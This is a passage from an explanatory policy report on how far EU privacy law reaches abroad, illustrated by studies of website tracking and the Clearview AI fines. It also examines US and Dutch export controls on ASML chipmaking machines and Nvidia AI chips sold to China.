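But the change was small. A fall of 2.2% from an average of about 15 domains is equivalent to one site in three dropping one outside domain. It also faded quickly. By November 2018 these sites were contacting considerably more outside domains than just before the law. Their use of cookies had returned to its earlier level by the autumn, though the fall lasted longer on sites the law covered. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups around the time Apple and Mozilla released browsers that blocked many tracking cookies.

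Peukert and colleagues are careful about calling the GDPR the cause, because the law could in principle have affected any website, which leaves their study without a proper control group. They found no significant change on piracy websites, which ignore most laws anyway, and websites made no comparable cuts when the EU adopted the law in April 2016. Both findings make a coincidence less likely.

The GDPR increased Google's market share, though many people thought the law was aimed at companies like it. About 2.4% fewer sites sent requests to Google's services after the law, but its competitors in advertising and analytics lost more. Its share of the visitor analytics market rose by 1.4 percentage points from about 39%, and its share of advertising technology rose by 0.4 points from about 27%. Peukert and colleagues think that websites worried about liability chose a large supplier with good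 lawyers. Google could also ask for consent once and use it across many products, while a small tracking company had to rely on the websites that carried its code to ask for consent. These shifts are small and were measured over only six months, but they matter for judging the law's effect because regulators did not intend to strengthen the dominant firm.

Frankenreiter looked for the Brussels effect in privacy policies rather than in companies' code. He collected the policies of 693 websites, mostly at weekly intervals, from November 2017 to October 2019. American sites rewrote their policies for the GDPR. Between April and July 2018, the average American policy grew by 16.7%, to 3,973 words, while European policies grew by about 60%. But much of the new American text gave rights only to Europeans.

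Frankenreiter had the privacy policies of 150 randomly chosen American websites coded by hand for nine things the GDPR requires, such as the right to have one's data deleted. By October 2018, 52 of the sites promised most of the nine to Europeans, but only 10 promised most of them to Americans. Amazon and WhatsApp changed their European policies and left their American ones alone, while Google and Facebook, WhatsApp's parent company, had adopted one policy for everybody. Pinterest showed everyone the same text, but it reserved certain rights for users in Europe.

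Ten sites out of 150 suggests a weak Brussels effect, but the count may understate it, because four of the five biggest online services adopted a uniform policy and they handle a very large share of people's data. Frankenreiter argues that cost was probably not their reason, so they could more easily abandon the policy. If separate treatment were too expensive, small sites and sites with many European visitors would be the most likely to adopt a single policy. But among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, the share of European visitors made no significant difference, and bigger sites tended to treat everyone alike. Dating and adult sites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy, also tended to do so. He suspects that companies wanted to attract customers or to persuade American politicians that no new law was needed.

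A company that extends GDPR rights to users worldwide can later limit them. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their data, but in January 2019 it limited this to "certain jurisdictions". A company with a uniform policy may also treat users differently. Facebook, for example, turned on facial recognition automatically for users outside the EU.

### A shield for Europeans

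The newest measurements come from January 2025, more than six years after the GDPR took effect. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, used a rented server in each of ten countries to visit the same 525 popular .com sites, and compared the 420 that loaded properly in all ten. Their software never clicked on a consent banner. European law treats that as a refusal, so a site should hold back its trackers, whereas Californian law leaves the site free to track.

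The sites made an average of 4.8 connections to trackers when visited from Germany and Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 they made from the eight other countries. Germany had the lowest average, at 4.2, and California the highest, at 11.7. In a smaller test on 36 sites, Yu and colleagues found that ignoring the banner instead of clicking to accept cut tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but by only 21.1% in California.

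The banners spread further than the protection they are meant to provide. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed a banner in all ten countries, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence of a moderate Brussels effect. Another 97 showed no banner anywhere. Most of the rest geofenced, meaning they treated users differently depending on the country they connected from. Sixty-eight sites showed a banner in Germany and Spain but in none of the other eight countries. Companies can buy geofencing as a service. In 990 of the 4,200 page visits, the site contacted an address at OneTrust, a large supplier of consent banners, that is evidently used to look up the visitor's location.

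Even the 28% may overstate the GDPR's reach. The researchers counted any visible notice about data as a banner, including notices that offer no way to refuse, and most of the ten countries have their own laws requiring some notice. Tracker counts are a better test, and by that measure visitors from outside Europe get much less privacy than Europeans do on the same sites. Yu and colleagues call the law mainly a "Brussels shield".

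Peukert and colleagues found a change outside Europe, and Yu and colleagues found a large gap between Europe and elsewhere, but the two findings are compatible. Peukert and colleagues compared websites with their own past, while Yu and colleagues compared countries with one another at a single point in time. Suppose a site contacted ten trackers per visitor before the GDPR, and afterwards contacted 9.8 for Americans and 4.9 for Europeans. The first study would record a 2% fall outside the EU and the second a 50% gap. The studies also covered different kinds of site. Nearly all of the fall in 2018 came from less popular websites, and the 599 sites in Peukert and colleagues' sample that ranked among the world's thousand most visited barely changed. Yu and colleagues studied only very popular sites, which can most easily afford to run a separate European version.

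Peukert and colleagues' archive loaded every page from California, so their main figures show what websites served to American visitors. Those figures would miss a company that switched off its trackers only for Europeans, so the results for European sites probably understate what the GDPR did for Europeans. The researchers also checked their results against data from users' browsers in Europe and America, and the direction was the same.

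Yu and colleagues can't prove that the law caused the gap, since they have no measurements of the same sites from before 2018. Cultural differences or advertisers' budgets might explain some of it, but it is hard to see why else 68 websites would single out Germany and Spain for banners.

Even in Europe, many websites do not fully comply with the GDPR. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries and checked whether visitors could refuse tracking as easily as accept it. The share of sites offering a proper "reject all" button rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024, which still left more than two-thirds short of one of the law's basic requirements. The software misses some buttons and many banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact levels.

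Compliance was higher in countries whose regulators had issued clear guidance and punished offenders. This finding favors regulators, and one of the researchers works for the French data protection regulator, but a French case supports it. In December 2021 that regulator sanctioned Google and Meta because their banners had an "accept" button but no equally easy way to refuse. Google then changed its banners across the EU, and Meta made similar changes beyond France. One member state's order thus changed what people saw in others, and both companies had a lot to lose in Europe.

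### Clearview AI, a company with nothing in Europe

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from public websites and social media and sells a search tool that matches a face against them. Its main customers are police forces. The company says it has gathered more than 60 billion images worldwide, and many almost certainly show Europeans who never agreed to this.

Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands found that Clearview had broken the GDPR. Their fines total nearly €100 million, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), a Reuters report. France fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. After the French decision, Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, said the company had no customers or premises in France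 and was not subject to EU privacy law. France fined the company again in May 2023 for not paying the original fine (Fortune, 2024).

There is little sign that Clearview has paid. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* describes the company as systematically ignoring the fines and continuing to operate. Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations* mentions "limited cases" in which it complied or paid, but the other coverage does not support this. The European decisions have therefore led to almost no compliance and had almost no effect. They may have helped to keep Clearview from selling in Europe, since regulators can punish a European police force or company that uses its tool, but this does not help the people whose faces are already in the database.

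Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. In May 2022, its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting British residents' images and delete those it had. Clearview appealed, arguing that the ICO had no jurisdiction over it.

The first tribunal ruled for Clearview in October 2023. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the judges accepted that the American company's activities fell within the law's territorial scope under Article 3, but found them outside its material scope, which Article 2 defines by subject matter. Clearview's customers were foreign police and government agencies, and the tribunal held that British data protection law did not cover that kind of work.

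Two years later the Upper Tribunal reversed this. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the tribunal upheld three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal. It ruled that Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that serving foreign governments did not exempt a private company. The case was to go back to the first tribunal, which had never considered whether the fine was justified. In December 2025, however, Clearview got permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal.

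That court heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment seems to have followed by early December. Clearview argued that matching faces is not the same as monitoring behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The campaign group Privacy International, which joined the case, argued that having foreign police as customers does not exempt a company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview also said that an order to delete data could end its business, which would be odd if it believed that British orders could not affect it. Its lawyers may be exaggerating, but perhaps Clearview expects that a final British judgment would trouble its customers or investors, or encourage regulators closer to home.

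### Why regulators cannot collect in America

A win in the Court of Appeal would settle who has jurisdiction, but the ICO would still have to collect the money. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, asked an outside lawyer how they could collect a fine abroad. The example was a Dutch fine of €525,000 on Locatefamily.com, a website that had not appointed a representative in the EU. The lawyer, Kastlová (2024), concluded in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* that such fines would be "with very high probability effectively unenforceable in the United States". This was her opinion, not the board's official position.

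American courts will often enforce a foreign judgment that compensates somebody for a loss, but they do not enforce foreign taxes, fines or other penalties unless a treaty or statute requires it, and none does for data protection. A fine meant to punish is a penalty even if it is called civil or administrative, and it remains one if a European court confirms it. Kastlová reviews the American cases, including the Yahoo litigation, and knows of no American court that has enforced a foreign penalty merely out of courtesy to another country.

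She suggests a few ways round the problem, none of them very strong:

- People whose data a company misused can sue it in Europe for compensation and then ask an American court to enforce the award.
- A regulator can try to recover costs instead of a fine. A state court in Arizona once enforced a Canadian regulator's claim for the cost of an investigation.
- A regulator can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American privacy enforcer, to take up the case. The FTC has agreements with the Dutch and Irish regulators, but these are voluntary and cover only conduct that is illegal in both countries.

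Kastlová also doubts that the EU was entitled to claim such broad jurisdiction. Under international law, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, but Article 3 applies to any company that targets or monitors people in the EU, however slight the effect. She warns that unenforceable provisions can discredit the law as a whole. Many lawyers would answer that a rule can be worth having even if some offenders escape, since it can still be enforced against anyone with assets in Europe and helps European customers know whom to avoid.

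On 28 October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some breaches of the GDPR a crime, so the managers could in theory go to prison. The complaint relies on governments' power over people's bodies, which Barlow conceded. Executives who ignore a fine may still care whether they can travel safely to Europe.

### Fines on companies that have something in Europe

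If Clearview had a bank account in Paris, France could seize it under ordinary French law. Kastlová therefore left companies with assets in the EU out of her study, and these include most of the best-known ones. Yu and colleagues count 833 fines in the EU, up to March 2026, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. These fines add up to just over €3 billion, about thirty times Clearview's total, and cover only one type of offence.

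Large companies often spend years appealing fines, but they have to pay if they lose. *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that in August 2026 TikTok lost its appeal against a £12.7 million British fine for illegally processing the data of more than 1.4 million children under 13. The ICO had imposed that fine under the same body of law as its fine on Clearview. Unlike TikTok, Clearview has no staff, advertisers or users in Britain, and it has spent more than four years arguing about whether the regulator may fine it at all.

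The GDPR's legal reach is much wider than its practical reach. Enforcement depends almost entirely on a company's need for access to the European market and on the assets it holds in Europe. Article 3 slightly strengthens enforcement against companies that have European customers but no European office. It adds very little against a company that takes data out of Europe and sells the results elsewhere.

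### Similar laws in other countries

EU law can also spread when other governments copy it. Brazil's data protection law follows the GDPR closely. India passed a law in 2023 that requires clear consent, and South Korea also requires opt-in consent. California's privacy act, in force since January 2020, borrowed the GDPR's rights to see, move and delete one's data. All of these laws protect residents against companies based abroad.

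When a government copies the GDPR because it admires the law, that is weak evidence of EU leverage, since nothing forced it to. The EU has more leverage over other countries when data leave Europe. In 2020 its highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American law did not offer protection "essentially equivalent" to Europe's. The United States and the EU then negotiated a replacement, under which American organisations can promise to follow a set of privacy principles and the FTC can act against those that break the promise. This gives Europeans an American enforcer, but only against companies that volunteer, and the list of principles is much shorter than the GDPR.

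The copied laws have had much less effect than the GDPR. Yu and colleagues rated countries by how actively their regulators enforce privacy rights online, and only Germany and Spain rated "high". Brazil's regulator has mostly punished data breaches, often by public bodies, and has done little about tracking. India had not begun to enforce its law. Singapore and South Africa have had privacy laws for more than a decade, since before the GDPR, but have seldom enforced them against online tracking.

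In South Korea, about 76% of the most popular local websites connected to at least one tracker, but only 1.8% showed a consent banner. The country's regulator has pursued large companies, including Meta, which it fined about $15 million after an investigation. Operators of local sites seem to have concluded that nobody would check on them. Operators of global sites appear to reason similarly, since ten of these sites showed banners only in Germany, Spain and Brazil, and only one grouped India with Germany. Yu and colleagues compared just ten countries, so their evidence for a link between enforcement and tracking is suggestive at best. Dimova and colleagues found the same pattern inside Europe, where the legal text is identical and only the regulators differ.

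### Second thoughts in Brussels

In the EU, compliance with the GDPR's consent rules was still rising six years after the law took effect, while the small changes on websites outside Europe had largely faded within six months.

Pressure to loosen the GDPR now comes from within Europe as well as from Washington. European businesses have long complained about the cost of compliance, and EU leaders worry about falling behind in AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier for companies to train AI models on personal data. Since some global firms apply their European policy everywhere, a weaker GDPR could lower their standards outside Europe.

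One part of the package would strengthen users' position by letting them set their browser once to send a signal refusing tracking, instead of clicking through a banner on every site. Websites would have to respect the signal. Yu and colleagues note that such signals are already much more common in the United States than in the EU. California, Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon recognise one of them, Global Privacy Control, as a valid refusal. California's attorney general has reached a $2.75 million settlement with Disney over its failure to honour users' refusals properly, including those sent by the signal.

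## Restrictions on chipmaking machines sold to China

Unlike Clearview, which could ignore European regulators because it had nothing in Europe, ASML has its headquarters and main factory in the Netherlands. It makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines and needs a Dutch licence to export them. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped letting it sell its best machines to China. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that none has gone there since. But China has made advanced chips with older ASML machines, which it bought legally in large numbers. People still disagree about how much the ban has held China back and whether it pushed China to build its own machines sooner.

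### How the machines print a chip

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The factory etches the pattern into the wafer and repeats the process for dozens of layers. Smaller features let a chip hold more transistors and do more work for the same power. The finest half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) that one exposure can print is

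half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k₁ depends on the chipmaker's skill but can't go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and put water between lens and wafer, a technique called immersion, which raises NA to 1.35. Their limit is about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an NA of 0.33, for a limit of about 10. (Names such as "7-nanometre chip" are labels for a generation of technology and no longer measure any particular feature.)

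EUV light is hard to work with because almost every material, including glass, absorbs it, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a laser that vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce the light. Each machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has over 100,000 parts. If its mirrors were as big as Germany, the largest bump would be less than a millimetre high. ASML spent about two decades developing EUV with specialist suppliers, including the German optics firm Zeiss and Cymer, a Californian maker of light sources. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV machine to market. ASML also ships about 90% of immersion DUV machines.

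A factory without EUV can split a dense pattern between several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. In principle, two exposures bring the 36-nanometre limit down to 18, and four bring it to 9. Each extra exposure adds time and defects, since it must line up almost perfectly with the one before. AEI estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts the yield (the share of chips that work) at below 50% for the 7-nanometre process of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, against 90% for TSMC. At half the yield, each working chip uses twice as much silicon. Few commercial firms would accept that, but SMIC has state support and customers who can't buy elsewhere.

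### A hub in an ally's country

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the theory of weaponized interdependence in 2019. They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it to watch what passes through or to cut others off. The state also needs laws and agencies capable of doing this, which is why the theory mostly describes American power. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment instructions. SWIFT is based in Belgium, and in 2012 the European Union, under pressure from Washington, made it disconnect Iranian banks.

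Lithography fits the theory well, since a single company, ASML, is the hub. Chipmaking machines are also unusually easy to police. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* notes that they are heavy, sell in small numbers and are difficult to install and maintain, whereas chips are small and easy to hide. DUV machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, often from ASML engineers in China, so the seller keeps some leverage after delivery.

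But the hub, ASML, is Dutch, and the United States has only indirect authority over it. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control goods made abroad if they are a direct product of American technology or software. ASML's machines also contain important American parts, including Cymer's light sources. The United States has usually preferred to persuade the Dutch government rather than use this rule.

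### Tightening the rules, 2018 to 2024

American officials began pressing the Dutch government in 2018, when SMIC was trying to buy an EUV machine. The Dutch cancelled the export licence in July 2019, according to a Reuters report cited in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In December 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. The restriction covered only equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres and below, and a DUV machine can make both old and new chips.

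For decades, the United States had let China buy older chipmaking equipment while keeping the country a few generations behind. In October 2022 the Biden administration applied some equipment controls to all of China and forbade Americans, including those working for foreign companies, to help its advanced chip factories. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that the rules left China with "few options for sourcing advanced chips from abroad". But the equipment rules could work only if the other main suppliers joined. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to join, in a deal the three governments never published.

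Japan then controlled a broad range of equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for advanced immersion machines. But the Dutch did not extend their rules to more equipment until September 2024, which by AEI's count gave Chinese firms two years to stock up. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes this delay as part of a recurring pattern, in which Washington announces a control but exempts Dutch and Japanese firms because their governments have their own rules. The matching rules arrive six months late or never, and meanwhile Chinese factories rush to order years' worth of equipment from the exempt firms. As of September 2025, ASML could still sell NXT:1980 machines, which can make 7-nanometre chips, even to some of SMIC's factories.

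American toolmakers also found a legal way around the rules, by shipping more of their machines to China from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. In 2021 the three largest sold 1.6 times as much equipment in China as the United States exported there, and by 2024 they sold 3.1 times as much. CSIS considers this shift one of the most striking effects of the controls.

### What China bought

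Chinese buyers took 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024, or about 90 of 129. AEI calculates that these 90 could process several million wafers a year at the 7-nanometre level. This theoretical ceiling assumes that factories install every machine, run it around the clock and use it for advanced chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's actual capacity for such chips to reach about 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, or roughly 540,000 a year.

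In July 2024 ASML's chief executive said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases, which CSIS takes as a sign that many of the machines were still waiting for installation. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the country's leading AI chips, went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 to spending $7.3 billion on it in 2024. ASML's sales in China rose 109% in a single quarter of 2026, according to Rochefort (2026), *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %*, but ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales for the year, compared with over a third in 2024.

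### What Huawei and SMIC made

SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, without EUV machines. Few people outside the industry noticed until August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. *High Technology Competition*, a chapter of an online book, says the phone "stunned analysts". The phone showed that the EUV ban couldn't stop China from making such chips, and attention moved to how many it could make.

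Estimates for AI chips differ enormously. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire collects several and adds two of his own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, has published the most detailed estimate for 2026.

| Source of estimate | AI chips in 2025 | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all of China) | 200,000 | – |
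| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | About 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Estimates of Huawei's chip output can be confusing, partly because some count finished chips and others count dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies, so a figure for dies can be twice the figure for chips. According to Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including enough for 600,000 of the 910C. Estimates also depend on where the dies came from. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in breach of American rules, and used them in many of the chips it shipped in 2024 and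 2025, so those chips are little evidence of what SMIC's machines can do.

The largest disagreement is over memory. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on advanced HBM, with full compliance required by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, more than half of the 13 million that China had acquired by September 2025. The 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. They also expected CXMT, China's main HBM producer, to make only enough in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and therefore forecast that Huawei's output would fall.

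Epoch AI thinks it has nearly doubled. Half of the 1.5 million chips Epoch estimates for 2026 are the Ascend 950PR, which seems to use slower, ordinary memory that CXMT can make in bulk. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this substitution because such memory suits leading AI models poorly. Another 430,000 chips use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, close to what Patel and colleagues had predicted. In November 2026, Downing reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

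Chip counts also overstate Huawei's strength. Epoch AI converts output into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of the 23 million expected from Nvidia in 2026, or about 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. The market researcher DIGITIMES puts Chinese companies' share of the world market for such chips at about 13% in 2026, but it counts chips shipped, regardless of their power. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei conceded in September that it could not meet demand.

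Only part of this gap comes from the EUV ban, because the memory controls are a separate measure and currently limit Huawei more. The EUV ban affects the quality of each chip. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 as Chinese production grows, and the weakness of Huawei's individual chips to become the main limit. If that is right, the EUV ban will matter more in a few years than it does now.

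### Did the ban work, or did it hurry China along?

McGuire argues that Huawei's small output "is evidence that the controls are working". AEI mostly agrees about EUV, but warns that the DUV gap could undo the benefit. How much the controls achieved depends on what would have happened without them. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips in 2026 if it had had enough HBM, but that estimate removes only the memory limit. Without any controls, Huawei would probably have gone on using TSMC, and Chinese companies would have bought mainly from Nvidia, which had about 90% of their market before the controls. China would have had far more computing power, but possibly less of it made in China.

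Critics say China learned to do without foreign suppliers because of the controls. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that tighter limits on DUV machines would speed up China's development of its own (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, citing Reuters). ASML would lose sales under such limits, but its argument isn't unreasonable. In 2019, before any significant control applied to Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory maker, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain. The company was reacting to US action against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm that lost access to American chips in 2018.

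This argument assumes that China would otherwise have kept buying foreign machines indefinitely. CSIS thinks that unlikely, because self-sufficiency in chips was already official policy in 2006. A Chinese roadmap from September 2015 set targets for producing immersion DUV machines domestically before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Research spending by China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS suggests that the early controls made China want its own machines more, while the later ones made it harder to get the foreign parts and advice needed to build them. It also acknowledges that stockpiling could explain the slowdown, since factories full of foreign machines need fewer Chinese ones. In 2023 Chinese firms supplied about 10% of the equipment that factories in China bought, or 15% by another estimate.

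China is at best on schedule to meet the targets it set in 2015, before the ban. SMIC was still testing a Chinese immersion machine after the 2025 deadline for making them. China reportedly has a prototype EUV machine, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says it won't be commercially viable before 2030. This is some evidence against the claim that the controls greatly sped up China's progress. It is not conclusive, because governments often miss such targets and China might have fallen further behind without the pressure.

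### Rare earths

Farrell and Newman expected targeted states to look for ways to escape or retaliate. China had its own chokepoint in rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside car motors, missiles and many electronic devices. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. Car factories in America and Europe soon ran short. According to Patel and colleagues, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume selling to China to restart the rare-earth shipments.

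In late September the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, closing a loophole through which subsidiaries had bought equipment. On 9 October China responded with much wider controls. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. This rule was extraterritorial, meaning that it claimed to bind firms outside China, and it closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. After Trump met President Xi Jinping on 30 October, both governments suspended their new rules for a year.

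China had regained access to some Nvidia chips and won a pause in a rule that would have made it harder to buy machines, but it had not gained access to EUV machines. Patel and colleagues note that Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM in the trade talks, but not on lithography. China's rare-earth controls gave it leverage over Washington because American factories couldn't quickly replace the magnets, just as Chinese factories can't quickly replace ASML's machines.

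### The dispute with the Dutch

In April 2026 American senators introduced the MATCH Act, which would further strain the alliance. According to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), the US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), which opposes the controls, cites a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American memory maker, has been a driving force behind the bill. Micron competes with CXMT, so it has a commercial reason to want Chinese factories short of machines.

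The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, says this would make it much more likely to pass. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," he told parliament in November. Much of the coverage comes from Chinese state media, which have an interest in showing a split between the allies. However, Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, reports the same objection for the European outlet The Next Web.

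Washington could probably impose its restrictions on ASML because the company's machines contain American parts. But foreign manufacturers might then look for ways to do without those parts. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers already require some equipment suppliers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'*).

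## Restrictions on AI chips sold to China

The US government depends on the Dutch government to keep ASML's machines out of China, but it can control AI chips more directly because Nvidia, which designs most of the leading ones, is an American company. Since October 2022, Nvidia has needed a licence to sell its best chips to Chinese buyers. It has generally complied with the letter of the rules, often by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, while others have smuggled stronger ones in through other countries. The middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

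China is still short of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. American rules explain part of that gap, but American companies also spend far more, and in 2026 the Chinese government held up chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell.

### How American law follows a chip

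Nvidia designs its chips in California and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a chip can reach a customer without entering the United States. American law still covers it under the foreign direct product rule, because TSMC makes it with American technology and software. The licence requirement still applies after the chip's first sale. A company in Malaysia needs an American licence to send a chip on to China or to sell one to a Chinese company within Malaysia. The rules treat a company as Chinese if it or its parent has its headquarters in China, even if its data centre is in Thailand.

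Washington can also punish foreign companies more effectively than Europe could punish Clearview. A foreign company that trades in Nvidia chips needs a continuing supply, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces the export rules, can forbid Nvidia and the server makers to supply it. That threat does little to deter a front company whose owners can set up another one. It does even less to deter dealers inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out.

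### Four years of changing rules

The rules rank chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly how many trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | American rule | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
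| October 2022 | Licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China | Nvidia sold China a version with slower connections between chips |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that caught this version too | Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for most of the world | The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted imports |
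| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Beijing let in only a few, and Nvidia had stopped shipping by November |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for five more countries | In force since 19 November |

Nvidia's H20 chip has about 15% of an H100's processing performance. China still bought almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, equal by Epoch AI's count to about 220,000 H100s. These sales were legal because the US government limited the performance of each chip, not the total computing power sold.

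The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a worldwide tiered licensing system with new controls on the trained parameters of some AI models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. For a year and a half after the Trump administration dropped the rule, it was unclear which parts still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed it in November 2026.

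### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

After a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which matches the H100 in processing speed and has better memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau had previously presumed it would refuse export license applications for such chips. It now reviews each application individually if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and meets a limit on memory speed.

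Under the conditions, Nvidia may ship China at most half as many H200s as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States, and Chinese orders must not delay deliveries to American buyers. The Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. Because of this testing, chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on them.

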